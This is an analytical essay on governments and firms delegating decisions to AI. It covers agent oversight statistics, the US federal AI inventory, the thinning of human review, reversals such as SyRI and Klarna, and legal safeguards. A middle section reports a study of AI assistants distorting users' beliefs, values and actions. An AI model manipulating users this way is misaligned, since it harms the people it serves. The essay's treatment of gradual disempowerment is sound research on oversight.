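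Anthropic also examined nearly a million actions by agents that its customers had built. A person appeared to be involved in 73% of them, and only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. People were involved in 87% of actions in the simplest tasks but only 67% in the most complex, partly because approving every step becomes impractical when there are hundreds of them. The most complex tasks are probably also the hardest to check afterwards.

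These figures come from one company's customers, and almost half of the actions were in software engineering. Claude itself classified the actions, and Anthropic often couldn't see what happened next. A person may have later reviewed some of the 27% of actions that appeared to have no human in the loop, and some of the people who appeared to be in the loop may have been clicking "approve" without reading.

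### The US federal inventory

US agencies must publish lists of the ways they use AI. The 2025 inventory contains 3,611 uses at various stages, and agencies had deployed or piloted about half of them (1,818), according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026).

The growth rate is uncertain. Global Government Forum calculates a rise of 105% from 1,757 uses in 2024. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* puts the increase at 69%, which implies a 2024 total of about 2,100. Brookings researcher Valerie Wirtschafter told FedScoop that the rise probably reflected both better reporting and more use of AI, as well as exceptionally fast growth in NASA's list.

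Agencies classed 445 of the uses as "high-impact", including 215 at the Department of Veterans Affairs, according to Government Executive (2026). The 445 uses make up about 12% of the inventory. The CIO Council's *AI in Action* reports that about 13% of uses in an earlier inventory could affect people's rights or safety, although the definition has since changed. The number of consequential uses has apparently grown, but their share of the inventory has not.

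The entries cover several degrees of delegation. A Veterans Affairs system that summarises clinical data counts as AI drafting if a doctor still reads the record. Another entry, a security tool, has "Automated Enforcement" in its title, which suggests that it can act by itself. The closest real counterpart to the benefits agency is the Social Security Administration, which listed 17 uses that support services to the public and benefits processing. Support for processing a claim could range from sorting the post to recommending a refusal.

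The inventory omits much AI use. *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), from the White House budget office (OMB), does not require agencies to describe every use of standard commercial software, and it exempts the Department of Defense. An official's use of an ordinary office chatbot to draft refusal letters might therefore never appear as a separate entry. According to Brookings, the inventory also leaves out AI deployed through the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting project. The number of uses listed is also a poor guide to the number of decisions, since one system might handle a million claims and another ten.

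Agencies also use AI in writing regulations. Newhouse (2026), in *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions*, reported growing concern that this could make agencies' decisions harder to explain and defend as the Trump administration pursues deregulation. Even if AI only drafts a rule, an unnoticed mistake matters more than one in a single case, because it applies to everyone the rule covers. US courts can strike down a rule that an agency has not properly justified, which gives officials a strong reason to understand what they sign, but courts can act only if someone sues.

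### Whether human review makes a system low-risk

Federal policy presumed that several of the Department of Homeland Security's AI tools were high-impact, but the department kept them out of that class by citing human review and arguing that officials did not rely fully on the tools' output. The policy defines AI as high-impact when its output is "a principal basis" for a decision with a legal or other significant effect on rights or safety. Agencies that use such AI must assess its effects, train their staff and let the people affected appeal, unless the agency's chief AI officer waives a requirement.

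Emily Froude, an analyst at the advocacy group Democracy Forward, disputes this reasoning in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance* (2026). She argues that people cannot review an AI system's output without being influenced by it. Her clearest example is a network of surveillance towers on the border, whose software assesses whether an object in a camera image is likely to be a person and alerts border agents. DHS says the AI "merely alerts" agents to something it was trained to detect. Froude replies that agents cannot watch the whole border themselves, so the alerts determine where they go.

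Her general claim is too strong. Experiments on human review have found people rejecting a great deal of machine advice, and an agent who reaches the spot can see whether a cow set off an alert for a person. DHS can also fairly say that an alert is not an arrest. But her example shows a weakness in the department's argument, because agents can check only what the software flags. If a tower detects 1,000 objects and sends 50 alerts, an agent may review every alert and still know nothing about the other 950 objects.

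The towers' software determines which places nobody will visit, and nobody routinely reviews those choices, although officially the towers only make recommendations and people decide. The same thing would happen at a benefits agency that investigated only the claimants its software marked as suspicious. Officials might consider each of those files carefully but have no part in choosing them.

### The official who called a human in the loop "untenable"

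On 21 October 2026, Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, told a technology conference in Washington that his agency could not keep a person involved in everything AI does. He said cuts to staff and contractors had made a human in the loop "untenable" because "we just don't have the resources anymore". Will (2026), in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*, reports that he wanted AI tools to do the work and then report back to staff. The tools would then move from recommending decisions to making them, and staff would find out afterwards.

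Rojas wanted each agent to have a minimal role and minimal access to other systems. He would let agents run without a person involved only in an agency that had a strong framework for managing risk, had analysed its networks and kept a protected zone between its internal systems and the outside world. He also wanted continuous monitoring and national regulation of AI, and partly disagreed with what he described as the administration's hands-off approach.

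These limits would help contain a security failure, since an agent that can open only one database cannot damage the others. They would do less to limit wrong decisions. An agent whose only permitted task is to reject incomplete applications could reject thousands of valid ones without exceeding its access.

Ajay Phogat, an adviser at US Customs and Border Protection, disagreed and supported keeping humans in the loop. He said that whoever gives a gun to a child is still responsible for the consequences. Other officials put more weight on governance than on approving each action. Joe Croghan of the National Institutes of Health said his institute was now building the means to apply policies and data rules, because doing it later would be "like herding cats". Bill Watkins of the National Nuclear Security Administration said his agency restricted itself to certain models and monitored them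 continuously.

Rojas's remarks are one official's opinion, probably about IT work more than decisions on farm payments, and they do not show how the department handles any particular case. But they are an example of an official citing budget cuts rather than better AI as the reason to delegate.

### Disempowerment patterns in conversations with an AI assistant

*Who's in Charge?*, published in January 2026, is the largest direct search for disempowerment in AI use. It studies individuals rather than institutions, though two of its four authors, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*. It describes people as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements do not reflect their own values, or their actions conflict with those values.

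In the paper's example, someone has to decide whether to support a building project that would destroy a forest. An AI assistant might wrongly convince them that the land is scrub, or pressure them into caring less about nature than they really do. Or they might know the facts and want to save the forest, but the comment they ask the assistant to write to the planners might misstate their position. The last case would also weaken a deliberate means of influencing government, because officials would receive a view the citizen does not hold.

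The study covered 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. It mainly measured the potential for disempowerment, such as an assistant confirming a delusion or a user handing over one personal decision after another, because researchers reading a conversation usually can't tell what a person truly values. A small AI model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and a larger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe". On a test set, more than 95% of the larger model's ratings fell within one level of a human's.

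Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300, and severe potential for distorted value judgements or actions was rarer. About 0.048% of conversations showed signs that a user had actually adopted a false belief, and 0.018% showed signs that a user had acted against their own values, for example by sending a message the AI had written and then regretting it. The true rates of actual harm are probably higher, because few people return to a chatbot to report their regrets.

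Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but in fewer than 1% of those about software. By the paper's estimate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for distorted beliefs.

The researchers classified more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment became more common, with a sharp rise around June 2025. The timing roughly matched the release of new Claude models, but the increase was spread over several months, so the new models can't fully explain it. Users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems, or a different group may have started leaving ratings. Users also rated these conversations more favorably than average, which suggests that user satisfaction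 is a poor safeguard.

The study did not measure institutional oversight. The researchers saw only single conversations on one company's consumer service and could not link conversations by the same user. They could not see whether an official copied the assistant's answer into a decision, whether a supervisor checked it, or whether the office still employed anyone who could have decided without it. An agency could lose its oversight by relying on thousands of routine summaries that look accurate, none of which would count as disempowering in this study. The low rates and the rising trend are therefore both weak evidence about whether institutions are safe.

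### Jobs and wages

Employment figures are a rough measure of how much institutions still need people. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that only 2% of firms in the US Census survey had AI-related job cuts. Cuts were more common in firms that used AI in more parts of the business or had invested more in it. Once the analysis accounted for those factors, it found no significant link between cuts and workers' own use of AI. This is consistent with the idea that jobs disappear when managers redesign an operation rather than when employees start using a chatbot, but firms that were already reorganising may have been more likely both to adopt AI extensively and to cut jobs.

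AI may affect young workers first. The Stanford researchers Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported in August 2026 that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers, although they found no widespread displacement. In November, the news site Head Topics reported that Statistics Canada had found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring. Youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests that something else caused at least part of the decline.

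Workers' share of US income has also fallen. The International Business Times reported in December that employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026. The year was on course to be the first with a share below half since records began in 1929.

None of these findings isolates the effect of AI. "Exposure" usually describes what AI could do in an occupation, not what employers have handed over to it. Interest rates and earlier bursts of hiring also affect exposed occupations such as programming. The labour share falls whenever profits and other income grow faster than pay, whatever the cause, and it was declining long before chatbots existed.

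Even if we take the figures at face value, the economies they cover still depend heavily on people. The gap for young workers is more worrying for oversight than its size suggests, because employers who hire fewer trainees may later run short of experienced reviewers.

### What the records leave out

Published figures on agencies and firms do not show how often reviewers overrule AI, how long they spend on each case, or how many decisions no person sees. All three would reveal more about human oversight than an adoption rate does, though each needs careful interpretation.

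An override rate is ambiguous by itself. The official in the earlier review example, whose software made 30 errors in 1,000 decisions, caught 18 of them and overturned about 19 correct decisions, an override rate of 3.7%. Someone who overturned 37 files at random would have the same rate but would catch only about one error. A rate near zero could mean that the software was excellent or that nobody was reading the files. Independent experts could find out which by deciding a sample of the cases again.

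Review times are easier to collect, because most case-management software can record when an official opens and closes a file. Very short times are more informative than long ones, since an official may leave a file open while doing something else. If the median review of a 30-page file lasted 20 seconds, officials could not have read the whole file in at least half of the reviews, even if the procedure required it.

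Decisions that no person sees are the hardest to count, partly because an agency can leave them out of its reports without saying anything false. If its software settles 95,000 of 100,000 claims and refers the 5,000 difficult ones to staff, the agency could truthfully report that officials review every referred claim. Its figures might also omit people whom an online form stopped from applying.

Tony Bader, co-founder of a technology company, recommends in the World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026) that organisations record what a system ranked, filtered out or presented as the default, as well as who approved the result. With such a record, an auditor at the benefits agency could sample files that the software never showed to anyone.

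## Evidence on whether delegated authority can be taken back

Institutions can delegate decisions to AI and review them badly for years, yet still be able to take them back. Disempowerment is permanent only if people have no realistic way to do so. Some firms and public bodies have dropped automated systems within a few years of adopting them, while others have spent decades trying to stop using software they no longer wanted.

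### How institutions become locked in

Lock-in is a state in which leaving a system costs so much that an institution keeps it even when it would prefer an alternative. Suppose the benefits agency would be $2 million a year better off if caseworkers decided claims again, but hiring them, training them and moving the records would cost $12 million. Leaving pays only if

yearly gain × years counted > cost of leaving,

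which here means counting more than six years. A minister who faces an election in four years would keep the software, and a planner who looked ten years ahead would drop it. A court can change this calculation by declaring the software unlawful, because the agency then can't choose to stay.

Losing staff makes it harder for an agency to stop using the software, since an office that has not hired for twenty years may need another ten to rebuild its workforce. It can also be harder if only the supplier understands the code when the contract comes up for renewal. If the agency replaced written case notes with 40 coded fields to suit the software, a caseworker who took over a file might find no recorded reason for any earlier decision. And if a statute gave the agency two days to decide each claim, because the software needs only a minute, caseworkers would have too little time to do the job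 lawfully.

Jedlička points out that lock-in often comes less from a technology's quality than from sunk costs, routines and the need to coordinate with others. His example is railway gauge, the distance between the rails. The United States had more than twenty incompatible gauges before the Civil War. But railways show that lock-in can end quickly. In 1886, after months of preparation, companies across the American South moved the rails on about 11,000 miles of track in two days. They had agreed on a date and still employed thousands of people who knew how to lay track.

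### Public bodies that could not leave old software

Britain's Post Office has run its branches on Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, since about 2000. Horizon reported shortfalls that did not exist, and courts relied on its figures to convict more than 900 people who ran branches. Courts in England and Wales presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence otherwise, so defendants had to find faults in a system they could not inspect. In 2019 the High Court found that Horizon had contained serious bugs, but the Post Office kept using it. One attempt to replace it had already failed, another ran late, and the Post Office repeatedly extended Fujitsu's contract because it had no other system ready.

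The US Internal Revenue Service keeps taxpayers' accounts in the Individual Master File, which dates from the 1960s. It began work on a replacement around 2000, abandoned it in 2009 and started another, which it had not finished by 2025. In April 2020, when unemployment claims surged, the governor of New Jersey publicly asked for volunteers who knew COBOL, a programming language from 1959. The historian Mar Hicks argued in *Built to Last* (2020) that the state's old COBOL system had coped and that a newer website in front of it had failed. If so, New Jersey is a better example of a government that no longer understood its own systems than of one stuck with bad software.

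But an institution can take back a decision without replacing the software. The Post Office had stopped prosecuting branch managers by 2015 but kept using Horizon, and Michigan restored a human check on fraud findings within two years but kept MiDAS. The strong claim is about authority, so dependence on a supplier supports it only if nobody can decide cases without the supplier's product. In Michigan, employees could still examine fraud accusations themselves, so that condition was not met.

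### The Dutch court ruling against SyRI

SyRI, short for System Risk Indication, linked personal data from Dutch public bodies to find people worth investigating for benefit fraud, tax fraud or breaches of labour law. It gave points for suspicious signs, such as a bank balance that had grown sharply in a year, and anyone who scored above a cut-off became a potential hit. Privacy groups and other organisations sued the state in March 2018. The country's largest trade union confederation joined the case, which they won in February 2020.

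The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020) gives the court's reasons for ruling against a government risk-profiling system. The government had not disclosed the risk model or the signs it used, and it did not tell people when the system had marked them for investigation, so they could hardly defend themselves. The state argued that analysts checked the results for mistakes before passing a name to investigators. The judges considered this check insufficient because nobody outside could see how the analysts made the final selection. They did not forbid risk profiling in general.

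The state had little to lose by giving up SyRI. It had started only five projects under the SyRI law, and inspectors had run 138 of the 160 joint anti-fraud projects between 2008 and 2014 without SyRI or its precursors. DutchNews.nl (2019) cited a report in the newspaper *de Volkskrant* that it was unclear whether SyRI had detected any fraud in four of the areas where the government had used it. Most of the burden of the reversal fell on the groups that spent nearly two years in court.

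The victory was also incomplete. The judges struck down the provisions specific to SyRI but left in place a broader one that lets public bodies share data to fight fraud. Lighthouse Reports' *The Algorithm Addiction* later reported that SyRI had resurfaced despite the ban. In March 2025 a new law on shared data took effect. According to the Government of the Netherlands' *Entry into effect of the Data Processing by Partnerships Act* (2024), it covers four existing partnerships, which deal with organised crime, financial crime and complex problems such as domestic violence. Computable reported that the trade union confederation and the national council for benefit claimants, which had both taken part in the SyRI case, opposed the law.

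The new law differs from SyRI in that it deals with largely different problems and people receive a notice when the partners exchange their data, which SyRI's targets did not. AlgorithmWatch's *How Dutch activists got an invasive fraud detection algorithm banned* (2020) also credits the campaigners with getting public bodies to consider less repressive methods. The ruling therefore changed how the state may use such systems, but opponents had to keep watching after they won.

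### Firms and schools that changed course

Zillow, a US property website, began buying homes in 2018 with the help of software that predicted what they would sell for. In the third quarter of 2021 it bought almost 9,700 homes and sold about 3,000. That November it closed the business because it could not forecast prices accurately enough. It expected to lose more than $500 million on the homes and cut about a quarter of its staff. Zillow reversed course quickly because the errors soon appeared in its own accounts. A benefits agency that wrongly refused claims would spend less, so its errors would not show up as losses.

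Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in February 2024 that an AI assistant had handled two-thirds of its customer service chats in its first month, doing the work of 700 full-time agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that focusing too much on cost had lowered quality. The company began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach one. Klarna kept the assistant, though many news reports presented the hiring as a retreat from AI. By November 2025 the company said the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents, so it had delegated more work overall even as it made it possible to reach a person again.

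In September 2026, Education Week reported in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?* that the two largest US school districts, New York City and Los Angeles, had announced bans on student use of generative AI. New York's ban covers elementary and middle schools, and the Los Angeles moratorium covers all students. Lessons could continue because teachers had taught without chatbots until less than four years earlier. But districts have little control over what students do at home, and the bans withdraw a tool from students more than they take back decisions delegated to AI. They are good evidence that large institutions can refuse a popular technology, but much weaker evidence about whether institutions can recover authority they have already delegated.

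### Whether these reversals were easy because people could still do the work

| Withdrawal | Time in use | Who could do the work afterwards | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| SyRI | About six years under its own law | Inspectors who had mostly worked without it | Other data sharing |
| Zillow's home buying | About three and a half years | Ordinary buyers and estate agents | Zillow's online price estimates |
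| Klarna's customer service | About 15 months before rehiring | New recruits and remaining agents | The AI assistant |
| School bans | Less than four years after ChatGPT's release | Teachers | Use at home and in New York's high schools |

In each case, plenty of people could still do the work, and none of the systems had been in use for even a quarter of a career. Customer service agents can learn the job in weeks. These reversals are therefore evidence that people can take back work soon after delegating it, but not that they could do so after thirty years, when everyone who had done the job unaided might have retired.

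In the late 1990s, the US Naval Academy dropped its course in celestial navigation (finding a ship's position from the stars) because satellite navigation was far more accurate. It brought the subject back in 2015, partly because an enemy might jam or hack the satellites. By then, nearly a whole generation of its graduates had missed the training. The Navy could recover the skill because merchant officers had kept learning it and textbooks described it fully.

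A benefits agency might find recovery harder, because much of what a good caseworker knows is not in a manual. Other cities and charities could still supply experienced people, unless they had lost the skill too, which could happen if they all bought the same software at about the same time. That is a reason to worry more about many organizations adopting the same system than about one office relying heavily on AI.

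### Jedlička's critique and the reply to it

Jedlička objects mainly that gradual accounts of AI risk describe societies sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Kulveit and colleagues, and the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh in a similar account, include feedback between the economy, politics and culture, but in their scenarios it always makes the danger worse. Jedlička calls this technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society follows. He borrows a metaphor from the historian Alex Roland, in which an invention opens a door and people decide whether to walk through it.

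He argues that resistance begins with how people interpret a change. Workers who blame AI for layoffs may organise against it even if bad management was the real cause. He cites the Luddites, who broke textile machinery in 1811 and 1812, and the Hollywood writers who demanded rules on AI during their 2023 strike. He adds that many workers now threatened by AI are highly skilled and may be better able to organise than earlier workers were.

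Jedlička also expects countries to diverge. The European Union has stronger employment protection and stricter AI law than the United States, and China's government tightly controls how companies deploy AI. He therefore doubts Kulveit and colleagues' fear that disempowerment would be global and permanent. If one country kept its caseworkers, another could learn from them, as the Navy could learn from merchant officers.

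Resistance often fails. Jedlička says that the direct impact of the Luddites and similar movements was often short-lived and that present protests are too small to halt the spread of AI. He also describes a possible bloc of "AI-loyalists", who would defend the technology because their jobs and investments depend on it. Kulveit and colleagues consider revolt but assume that security forces with AI could contain it. Resistance can also come too late. An office's 200 caseworkers could stop its work by striking, but once software has replaced them, a strike by the ten people who supervise it might go unnoticed for a week.

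The reversals support part of each position. Organised opponents defeated SyRI, and public pressure helped end Robodebt, so accounts that leave out resistance omit something important. But SyRI's opponents needed almost two years to stop a little-used system, and Robodebt lasted more than four years. Zillow and Klarna faced no protest movement but changed course because poor results threatened their business. Commercial failure therefore also limits risk, often faster than a lawsuit does, but only where the institution bears the loss.

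The 2023 writers' strike shows most clearly that resistance depends on leverage. The writers had leverage because studios still needed scripts from people, and after 148 days they won limits on how studios could use AI. If AI stopped improving, most workers would keep some leverage of this kind, so Jedlička's objection is stronger in that scenario than if AI keeps improving. The objection is weakest for claimants, who cannot withhold anything the agency needs. The cases come from democracies with independent courts and a free press, so they provide little evidence about countries without them.

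### Legal rights to human review

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects. The right does not apply if the person explicitly consents, a contract requires the decision, or a law authorises it. In the first two cases, the person can still ask for human intervention and contest the result. A law that authorises such decisions must include suitable safeguards.

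Two European court rulings in 2023 make it harder for an agency to escape the law on automated decisions by having an official sign whatever the software recommends. In the first, Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases of drivers it removed from its platform after software flagged them for fraud, but an Amsterdam appeal court found that the human involvement was little more than symbolic. Later that year, the EU's highest court ruled that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it.

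They establish what the law requires but don't show how well the resulting review works. A claimant who wins a human review may get an official who has 37 seconds for the case and no experience of deciding claims, and Green's evidence suggests that such review often fails to protect people. The right to review also helps only those who know about it and use it.

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, goes further by regulating how organisations prepare for oversight. Suppliers of "high-risk" systems, which include those that decide eligibility for public benefits, must design them so that people can understand their limits, override them and stop them. Suppliers must also help overseers stay aware of automation bias. Organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

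These duties have no track record yet because EU legislators agreed in 2026 to postpone them from August of that year to 2 December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. A system already on the market before the deadline is covered only if its design later changes significantly. This exemption matters especially under a plateau, because a company could keep using an unchanged model for years without meeting the duties. Public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their systems stay the same, so the benefits agency would have less room to avoid the law than a private lender.

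Evidence from elsewhere suggests that the duty to make people aware of automation bias will achieve little on its own. The Pakistani physicians had 20 hours of training in evaluating AI output, yet errors planted in the advice still lowered their scores. The requirement for authority and competence looks more promising, but regulators would have to check it by testing overseers on cases with known errors, not just by looking at an organisation chart.

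### Liability, staffing, practice and exit terms

Liability has been tested for longer than most safeguards. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about C$800 because its chatbot had given him wrong information about a fare, and it rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Robodebt's victims received far more compensation. Both cases show that courts can make institutions pay for automated errors, but the payments came after the harm, and neither case shows that the risk of having to pay made anyone check more carefully.

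The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers software, applies to products sold from 9 December 2026. It covers injury, damaged property and lost data, but not the money a family usually loses when it is wrongly refused housing support. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025, so claimants would still depend on ordinary administrative appeals.

Hospitals provide good evidence that a legal minimum can change staffing and outcomes. A 2016 law in Queensland, Australia, limited many wards to an average of four patients per nurse during the day. In a 2021 *Lancet* study, McHugh and colleagues compared 27 hospitals covered by the law with 28 others. The odds of dying within 30 days fell by about 11% in the covered hospitals and did not fall significantly in the rest. But nurses care for patients directly, and a rule that kept 40 officials at the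 benefits agency would preserve little skill if they spent their days approving recommendations.

Regular work without AI would address that weakness, as simulator sessions are meant to do for pilots, but nobody has tested this in a long trial with officials who supervise AI. An agency could start with a modest trial in which staff at half its offices decide one claim in twenty without AI, and staff at all its offices take the same test after two years.

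Contract terms can make it easier to leave a supplier. Since September 2025, the EU's Data Act has required cloud providers to let customers switch with no more than two months' notice, and from January 2027 providers may not charge for switching. The rules are too new to judge. They would help the benefits agency recover its data, but the agency would still lack the caseworkers who left ten years earlier. Running one district without the software for a month and seeing what failed would be a better test of an exit plan.

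Lock-in is easiest to avoid before buying the system. In the Federation of American Scientists' *How State Leaders Can Put People First in AI Decision-Making* (2026), Nicole Ozer and Brady Hirsch recommend that US states first decide whether to use AI for a task at all. They argue that too many leaders accept claims about its benefits and go straight to planning how to introduce it. The advice fits the SyRI case, where a small trial might have shown the government that the system found little fraud. The recommendation remains a proposal, and it can't help agencies that have already lost their staff.

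### The call for institutional reform

Most of these safeguards try to protect existing arrangements, such as an official's signature or a right of appeal. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that protecting them is not enough, because institutions are an important source of stability but need "serious reforms" to keep serving their purpose. The essay announces STABL, a non-profit research organisation that will study how AI affects institutions and how to make society more resilient.

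Kapoor and colleagues place their view between two others. Technological determinists, a group in which they include many AI company leaders and some of the industry's strongest critics, expect superintelligence to overcome every social obstacle. Others treat existing professions and procedures as fixed and want to fit technology around them. Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing change can give people useful time, but they object when preserving the status quo becomes a goal in itself. For example, they say a sceptic may be right that slow clinical trials would limit the benefits of AI-designed drugs, but should then ask whether trials could be faster without becoming less safe.

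The same reasoning would lead the benefits agency to question its old procedure, including the rule that an official approves every file. Kapoor and colleagues expect AI to keep improving quickly, but this part of their argument does not depend on that expectation.

Their proposal is in tension with Jedlička's hopes for resistance, though. The professional norms, regulations and political opposition that Kapoor and colleagues regard as bottlenecks also give people ways to refuse or reverse a change. A reform that removes a slow human step may remove the last staff who could do the work without AI. Reformers could reduce that risk by deciding which skills to keep before they streamline a procedure, but the essay sets out a research agenda, not a tested method for doing this.

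### Caputo and Broughel on accountable agencies

The legal scholar Nicholas Caputo thinks AI could make government easier to oversee. His paper *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) describes a "capability-accountability trap", in which agencies need expertise to deal with complex problems, but that expertise makes their decisions hard for judges, legislators and the public to follow. US law has responded by requiring agencies to provide more records and reasons, which have themselves become hard to follow. For example, the Environmental Protection Agency took three years to change one number, its limit on fine-particle pollution. It processed 700,000 comments and published a 200-page preamble, although the law calls for a "concise" statement.

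Caputo argues that AI could lower the cost of understanding such decisions, by translating technical material and finding the assumptions on which a conclusion depends. He proposes three legal changes:

- Agencies would keep a dossier on each AI system, recording its purpose, tests, monitoring and versions.
- A change to a model that amounted to a change in the rule it applies would require a new public procedure.
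- Courts would defer to agencies that had audited their systems to set standards, and no longer to expertise as such.

He thinks agencies could build the basic version with existing AI, so it would still be possible in a plateau. He also hopes, more speculatively, that advances in AI research will let overseers verify an agency's reasoning directly, which a plateau would prevent or at least delay. Under the second proposal, an unchanged model would never trigger a new procedure, even if rents, jobs and family life had changed so much that its old decisions no longer made sense. Agencies would therefore also need to repeat their audits on a fixed schedule.

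The economist James Broughel doubts that better tools would change how agencies behave. In *A Busier Government, Not a Better One* (2026), a response to an essay by Caputo, he argues that the main constraint on government may be incentives, not information. Officials who have already chosen a policy could use AI to write a more polished justification for it. Making an agency's published reasoning easier to read helps only if the agency actually used that reasoning to decide.

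Broughel also worries about the information that agencies receive. Writing an expert comment on a proposed rule used to take time and money, which suggested that the sender had a stake in the rule and something to say about it. With AI, it takes little of either. New York's attorney general found that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments on a 2017 internet rule, submitted before modern chatbots existed, were fabricated. If officials respond by discounting all comments, people with real knowledge have less reason to write, and agencies lose a way to correct their mistakes. Almost all of the 52 offices in an earlier government survey said that comments had led to some substantive change in their rules.

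In a note published with Broughel's essay, Caputo accepts that agencies need the right incentives and that legal reform is probably necessary. But he argues that Congress, courts and the public could use AI to examine agencies directly, which would make it riskier for agencies to give false justifications.

The cases of automated government support Broughel over Caputo on what agencies would do unprompted. Robodebt's managers misled other officials about averaging, and software that wrote clearer memos would have helped them do it. Caputo is more convincing about what outsiders could do with the right access. SyRI's judges ruled against the state largely because it would not let anyone verify its model, and a dossier with honest test results would have given them something to examine. Someone other than the agency would have to produce those results, using a sample of real files that the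 agency had not selected.

If AI stopped improving, agencies and their overseers would eventually have similar tools, so neither could rely on having better software. Overseers would still need a legal right to see the agencies' files and enough staff who could recognise a bad decision even when its justification was well written.
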